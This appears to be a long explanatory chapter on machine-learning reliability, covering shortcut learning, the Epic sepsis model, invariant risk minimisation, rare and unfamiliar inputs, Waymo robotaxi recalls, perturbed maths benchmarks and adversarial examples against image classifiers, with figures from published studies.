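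D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained image, text and medical models, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. These models had nearly the same test scores but differed more on "stress tests", such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Underspecification may also partly explain why Miller and colleagues' tissue-image models, which were equally accurate at the training hospitals, differed so widely at a new one. To choose between such models, a developer needs test cases in which the competing features lead to different predictions.

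### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases. *A Systematic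 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals.

Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

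A model trained on such a label learns to predict when doctors will act, and this one also had antibiotics among its inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore measured how well it worked before doctors had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and three cut-off times:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
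|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

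The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates the model's reliance on doctors' orders, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data of every kind. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, having less data explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and reliance on orders explains the other 0.06. The way the researchers scored each stay could also give an AUC below 0.5, even if higher scores did not indicate lower risk. They used the highest score before the cut-off, and patients who never received such an order had their whole stay to reach a high score.

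Yang, Jiao and colleagues explain that hospital records contain both signs of the patient's condition and traces of what clinicians think about it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and since doctors are often right, the order predicts sepsis. Minimising average error therefore gives weight to the order, just as it did to the metal marker. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models built on full records.

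This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model trains on information that would not exist at the time of prediction, such as a discharge code. Here the order for cultures is already in the record when the model runs, so checking timestamps does not reveal the problem. Testing at another hospital can also miss it, since doctors there order cultures when they suspect sepsis too. Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose that evaluators choose in advance an observable sign of clinical recognition, such as the first relevant order, and score only the predictions made before it. They acknowledge that a doctor may have worried for hours before ordering anything, and that this can already have affected which measurements the staff took.

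Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, and it released the new model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2 as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis as the label. The model's inputs still include medication and procedures.

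Version 2 of the sepsis model is clearly better than version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same visits. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. At Michigan, version 2 scored 0.80 on this test, while version 1 had scored 0.47 on a similar test in an earlier study, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

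Some of this success may still come from doctors' behaviour. The 2026 study counts a case as sepsis only if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated cases. The model's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using version 1.

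### Invariant risk minimisation

One family of remedies changes what training rewards. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. The usual version minimises

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

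The slope is how fast the error in that environment would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up slightly. It is zero when the outputs already have the best scale for that environment. The number λ sets how heavily a non-zero slope counts.

In the X-ray example, suppose the marker matches the diagnosis 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. Its best weight is 0.85 in the first and 2.20 in the second, so a model that relies on the marker incurs a penalty in at least one of them. The patch matches the diagnosis 80% of the time in both environments, so its best weight is 1.39 in both. With a large enough λ, the trained model doesn't use the marker.

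Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts in three ways, by inserting words that usually matched the label, by giving words and label a hidden common cause, and by selecting which texts to keep. They then reversed each shortcut in the final test. Across the nine combinations of text and shortcut, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than standard training before the reversal and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate after it. For book reviews with inserted words, the reversal reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 11.7% with standard training and from 75.8% to 67.2% with IRM.

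The trade is worthwhile if the shortcut will mislead the model often enough. In the book-review case, IRM loses 5.6 points on ordinary inputs and gains 55.5 on reversed ones, so it scores higher overall once reversed inputs exceed 5.6 / (5.6 + 55.5), or about 9% of traffic. Across the nine combinations, this break-even share ranges from about 4% to 36%.

The results are less dramatic when the shortcut has some meaning of its own. In one experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A mild penalty raised accuracy on the mixed test from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times larger made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%. All these experiments trained only the last layer of a small language model, so the results may not carry over to larger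 models trained in full.

The main objection to IRM is that somebody must divide the data into environments between which the shortcut varies. Grunenwald and colleagues could do this because they had created the shortcuts. If the environments are identical, IRM gives the same result as standard training. Earlier tests on naturally occurring groups found no consistent advantage for IRM. The Epic case looks particularly hard. If doctors at every hospital order cultures when they suspect sepsis, the order predicts sepsis consistently across hospitals, and IRM would probably keep it as a feature.

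### Training on many known shortcuts

Training a model on many known shortcuts might get around the objection, in the hope that the model also learns to resist unknown ones. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tried this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to find errors that a shortcut might explain. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. They then generated pairs of images with and without the misleading feature, and kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 points or more. This left 124 shortcuts.

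Fifteen models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original images, where random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 64.0% to 85.5%. The scores on the original images were below chance partly because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had failed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

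Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, did improve accuracy on new shortcuts. After fine-tuning on generated images, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on shortcuts it had not trained on, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. By the same break-even calculation, this fine-tuning raises overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of questions contain a misleading feature. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set made both changes smaller, with accuracy reaching 64.8% on the new shortcuts and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

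Yang, Lee and colleagues interpret the loss of ordinary accuracy as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for some of that accuracy. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may have learned a new shortcut. Every generated training image contained something that suggested a wrong answer, so avoiding the most obvious answer would have worked well on those images but poorly on ordinary questions. A simple warning in the prompt about misleading features reduced ordinary accuracy less than fine-tuning did. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only about two points.

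### When nobody knows the groups

Other methods try to improve accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO, a standard one, trains a model to minimise the error of whichever known group has the highest error. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) object that the groups that matter may become known only after release, as happened when new COVID-19 variants appeared. They prove that every population has at least one group for which, if it is left off the list, either the ordinary model already meets Group DRO's goal for the remaining groups, or Group DRO can return a model that does worse than the ordinary one on the omitted group. The proof does not show that every omitted group suffers.

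Their own method, MARLA, needs no group labels. It starts from an ordinary trained model and a held-out fifth of the training data, and gives more weight to examples whose correct label the model considered unlikely. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these examples vary most, and learns a correction to the outputs that can use only those directions. The results below, in percent, come from tests without any group labels:

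| Data | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | MARLA, average | MARLA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, with background as the shortcut) | 84.1 | 69.1 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 95.0 | 57.6 | 95.2 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 85.4 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 81.0 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 69.7 |
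| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6 | 41.7 | 79.6 | 75.3 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 80.0 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 95.1 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 94.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all seven datasets, and average accuracy fell substantially only on the chest X-rays, by 9 points. The gain in average accuracy on CivilComments is doubtful, because another comparison in the same paper lists standard training at 92.3%. Methods that don't use group labels can also lower worst-group accuracy. On the heart patients, an earlier method called Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on its own mistakes, had a worst-group accuracy of 67.2%, 26 points below standard training.

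Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled examples can misdirect MARLA, since a good model also assigns low probability to a wrong label. MARLA changes only the final outputs, so it cannot restore a feature that the model never encoded. It also needs examples of the failure in its data. If every pneumonia image in the X-ray example had carried Hospital A's marker and no healthy image had, following the marker would never have caused an error on the training data.

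## What happens on rare and novel situations

A model has few training examples of rare situations and none of new ones, so its behaviour in both depends on how it generalises from common inputs.

### Why rare cases stay poorly learned

Rare inputs carry little weight in the average error that training reduces. If one driving scene in 10,000 shows a person directing traffic by hand, a model that gets every such scene wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% on a type of scene that makes up half the data raises accuracy by 0.5 points, 50 times as much.

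A dataset of a million scenes would contain about 100 with a person directing traffic. Developers can give those scenes extra weight, but the model then trains on the same few examples repeatedly and may memorise them without learning what they have in common.

Combinations of conditions make the shortage of data worse. Ten conditions, such as weather, light and road surface, with five possible values each, give 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million combinations. An eleventh condition raises the total to about 49 million, so the developer would need five times as much data to have the same amount for each combination. A model doesn't have to see every combination if the conditions act separately, but some interact. Low sun and a wet road may each be easy to handle, but together they produce glare that hides the lane markings.

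Events that are individually rare can be common as a group. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average, it meets some odd event about every 100 miles. After a million miles of data collection, about 37% of the kinds would still be missing from the data, and the car would meet one of those about every 270 miles. Ten million miles would capture nearly all the kinds, but some events on real roads are much rarer than one in a million miles.

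### Counting trials without a failure

A clean record on a rare situation is weak evidence unless it is long. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%, so the true rate could still be that high. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

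The trials have to be of the rare situation itself. If it comes up on one trip in 1,000, then 3,000 encounters take about three million trips. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the software. And 3,000 encounters on one street in one afternoon provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones, because whatever makes the first succeed probably makes the others succeed too. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but only of situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

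### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

One might hope that a model would at least be unsure when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary classifiers often are not. A classifier computes a score s for each category it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of category k = exp(s_k) / sum over all categories of exp(s)

The probabilities always add up to 100% across the known categories, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

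Take a classifier that separates cats from dogs by weight alone, with

log-odds of "dog" = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 8)

The cat-or-dog classifier gives an 8 kg animal a 50% chance of being a dog and a 12 kg animal an 88% chance. It gives a 500 kg horse log-odds of 246 of being a dog, which is a higher probability than it gives any real dog. Its confidence depends on how far an animal lies from the boundary between cats and dogs, not on whether the training data contained similar animals. The training data contained no horses, so training could not correct this error.

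Neural networks can also be highly confident about inputs unlike those they were trained on. In the most common kind, the input space is divided into regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input. The outermost regions extend infinitely, so the gaps between scores can keep growing as the input is scaled up. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that scaling up almost any input far enough pushes such a network's confidence towards 100%. Pixel values are limited, so photographs can't be scaled up that far. But a network that was never trained on horses can still confidently label a horse "dog" if features such as fur and four legs favour "dog" strongly enough over the other categories.

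### Detection and abstention

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system abstains, either passing the input to a person or taking a safe default action such as stopping. The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest probability is low, and would miss the horse. A detector that measures how far the input lies from the training examples would catch it.

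But unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult, as Guan and Zhou found with the Philips images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a move in research towards failure detection, which aims to find the inputs a model would get wrong, whether or not they belong to a new category.

Abstention trades coverage for a lower error rate. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 inputs are familiar, with a 1% error rate, and 50 are unfamiliar, with a 40% error rate. Suppose too that the detector cannot tell which inputs within each group the model will get wrong:

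| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Coverage | Error rate on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.95% |
| Lenient | 5% | 80% | 91.3% | 1.43% |
| Strict | 30% | 95% | 66.8% | 1.15% |

The lenient threshold halves the error rate and reduces coverage by about 9 points. The strict one sends nearly four times as many inputs to people but lowers the error rate by only another 0.28 points. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reduce the 1% error rate on familiar ones.

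The workload also depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share rises from 5% to 25%, the lenient threshold passes 23.8% of inputs to people instead of 8.8%. An operator who hired enough staff for an ordinary day would then have far too few.

### Tests on unusual images

OODBench tests vision-language models on everyday photographs and street scenes. Lin and colleagues paired each image with an object in it, such as a chair, and had two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, rate how well the object's name matched the image. A pair counted as hard if both models rated the match as poor, and as simple if only one did. The models being tested then had to answer both whether the image contained the object and whether it did not, so guessing would score 50%.

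| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

Most of the ten models failed mainly by overlooking objects. LLaVA-NeXT found 41% of the objects in hard pairs, compared with 84% in ordinary ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard pairs to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78.1%.

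The objects in OODBench are mostly common, and a pair is hard because the object is in the background, has little to do with the rest of the scene or has an unusual shape. Lin and colleagues also could not inspect the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, and took the drop in accuracy as a sign that the images were out of distribution for those models. OODBench is therefore better evidence that models overlook inconspicuous objects than that novelty causes the errors. The named models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures do not describe the best current ones.

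Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested newer models on unusual combinations. They started with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and had the language model GPT-6 Luna propose ten variants, each with one unusual addition. An image generator drew the variants, an object detector rejected pictures with no dragonfly, and the researchers kept the picture that a weaker model found hardest. They repeated this twice, and the final picture for the dragonfly caption showed a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets.

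Four image classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one addition to the picture, about 50% after two and 24% after three. Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point on generated pictures without additions, so the artificial look did not cause the drop. Vision-language models' accuracy on questions about images fell by about 23%. Training the classifiers to handle adversarial inputs or distribution shift did not help.

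Some of this loss probably comes from test pictures that don't contain the object they are meant to show. When people checked a sample, about one in six of the pictures the detector had accepted had this fault. A model that finds no dragonfly in such a picture is right, but the test counts it as wrong. Keeping the hardest picture each time would tend to keep more of these faulty pictures.

### Robotaxis in unusual situations

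Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced an edge case on public roads on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), quoted at length by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some had to wait for a reply. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his home.

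Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The system had a working rule for the edge case of a single dark traffic signal, but thousands of dark signals at once overloaded the people the rule relied on. It would be a mistake to apply the 3/n formula to Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings and infer a failure rate below about 0.04%, because the figure counts only successes and the crossings all took place in one city on one day. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

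*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault behind the school-bus recall to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

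Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Stopped school buses are common, so the case is as much about a faulty update as about an unfamiliar scene. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator, mentions 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented. Neither count includes the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

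The update did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Abstention had worked as intended, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update was complete.

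In April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. An OOD detector would not have helped much, because the car had already identified the hazard but lacked the right response to it. On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by barring its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix for 3,791 vehicles.

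The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones near Phoenix six times in April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to a recall report from NHTSA (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's listing, reports that the company began a software update on 16 June.

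On 5 November three more cars entered an active construction closure, this time on Highway 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

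Two more recalls followed, covering all 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had already deployed the fix for hand signals but was still developing the one for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The cars would have to pass about 30,000 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that a new fix fails at fewer than one closure in 10,000.

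A dangerous scene can also be familiar. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Schmidt and colleagues would probably not count such a scene as a corner case.

### Language models on altered and unsolved problems

With language models, it is harder to tell whether a test question is new, because the training text may include it. Researchers therefore began testing models on altered versions of known problems. In 2024, work such as GSM-Symbolic, which used variants of school maths problems, found that models often solved the original but failed when the numbers were changed. Those models are now several generations old.

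In June 2026, Barker, Lakha and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models, using small numbers, in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. Their software extracts the formula, changes the numbers and recalculates the answer. In the altered version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

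Researchers started with 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. They altered only the 1,885 that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had solved, and kept the 732 altered versions that passed strict automatic checks.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Reported drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
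| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 |

The reported drops are measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved the original version of every problem in the altered set. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 had not, so their reported drops are too large. GPT-OSS failed on 115 of the 2,000 original problems, which left 1,885 as sources for the altered set. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000, so it must have solved between 1,544 and 1,659 of those 1,885, or 82% to 88%. If the 732 that passed the checks are typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek-R1's real drop is between 1 and 7 points. The same calculation gives 6 to 12 points for Gemma4.

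Even the 12.2 points for GPT-OSS may be too high. It may have solved some of the original problems by luck, and Barker and colleagues do not report how often it would solve the same unaltered problems a second time. They also acknowledge that some altered problems may be faulty and that some apparent errors may be answers that were cut off or hard to read automatically.

The models solved 96.6% to 100% of the altered problems in two simpler sets, MAWPS and MultiArith. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the original MAWPS problems and 96.6% on the altered ones. New numbers are unlikely to have made the problems easier, so the selection and checks probably removed many of the difficult or faulty ones. GPT-OSS solved all 570 altered MultiArith problems, but by the 3/n formula its error rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as about 0.5%.

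None of these three models is among the strongest of 2026. The strongest systems have solved open research problems in mathematics, including famous ones. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the systems could not have recalled the solutions from their training text. These results rule out the claim, which some people drew from the 2024 tests, that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. A new proof can still combine known techniques, so many parts of a new problem may be familiar.

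Altered school problems measure how often a model errs on small variations of a familiar task. An open problem needs only one correct proof, and because mathematicians or software can check a proof, a system can fail many times first with little harm. A model that answers a customer's question or drives past a school bus usually gets one attempt, often with nobody checking it. The error rate matters more for that use than the hardest problem the model has solved, and estimating it takes many trials on the kind of input the model will receive.

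## How small deliberate changes cause errors in perception models

Models encounter rare inputs by chance, but an attacker can deliberately turn an easy input into a difficult one. For an image classifier, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers discovered this more than a decade ago, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still rates neural networks far below human vision at resisting such changes.

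### The attacker's problem and robust accuracy

Write x for an image, y for its label and L for the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

Two common measures of a change's size are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a maximum norm of 8/255, so each colour value, stored as a number from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

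Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still gets right under every change within the limit. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because making no change is one of the attacker's options. Nobody can measure it by trying every change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with 17 permitted settings for each, the number of altered versions has nearly 3,800 digits.

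Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. The strongest attackers have the model's parameters and can calculate its gradient, which here means how the loss changes with each colour value. Some defences disrupt that calculation without removing the errors. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence.

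### Many small changes that add up

Take a model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, every change moves the score in the same direction:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

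√10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "dog" and starts at 5, a probability of 99.3%. The random change barely affects it. The aligned change can lower the score to −5, a probability of 0.7%, even though it alters no input by more than the random change does. The aligned change shifts the score more by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, or about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

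Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like this linear model. If so, one gradient calculation should be enough to find a damaging change, and for the small networks of the time it was. One network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the cancellation in the example would suggest.

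Near-linearity could also explain why an image altered to fool one model often fools another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with the other's. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

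*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Typical networks are linear only within separate regions of their input space, and the paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions. The network was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results rule out the claim that a network is linear around an image. The arithmetic can still apply, because a score's slope can change at many boundaries while the score keeps moving mostly in the same direction. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why training makes a network so sensitive to patterns that people can't see.

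### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns do help predict the label. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number calculated from the image x, with an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Many features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training relies on them because they reduce the average error, which is also why it relies on shortcuts.

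To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new category at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary model would put it in the new category, then changed its label to match. A person looking at the new training set would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". A new model trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test set, where guessing would score 10%.

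In a harder version, every picture in one category got the same new label, so the features people recognise consistently indicated the wrong answer. The fresh model still scored 43.7%, so the small changes must have carried information about the categories that also holds for unaltered pictures.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found a second kind of adversarial example that does not depend on such features. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting weights and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' average output. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature that any copy would learn from the data; otherwise, it had exploited a blind spot specific to the attacked model.

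At a limit of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary model left the copies' output nearly unchanged, compared with 0.2% at 8/255, the limit researchers usually test. So blind spots matter mostly for very small changes, and fragile features explain nearly all the successful attacks at 8/255.

Crawford and colleagues tested a defence that applies random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. It restored the right answer for 86% of images built to exploit one model's weaknesses, but for only 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images. A developer who tested it only on the first kind would badly overestimate how well it works on ordinary ones.

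It is less clear what the fragile features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset.

### The link to errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often models fail on noisy ones. For a linear model, the distance from an image to the nearest error is

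d = σ × z(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, μ is the model's error rate on noisy copies of the image, and z(μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, then z is 2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, which is 24 times as far away as the nearest error. This is because random noise spreads over 3,072 dimensions and moves the picture only a little in the direction of that error.

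Neural networks followed the formula fairly well. For most test images, the nearest error that Ford and colleagues could find was about as far away as a linear model's would be. They also applied a theorem that holds for any model. If the error rate on noisy copies is μ, at least half of those copies lie within σ × z(μ) of an error. To double that distance from 0.23 to 0.46, a developer must cut the error rate on noisy copies from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

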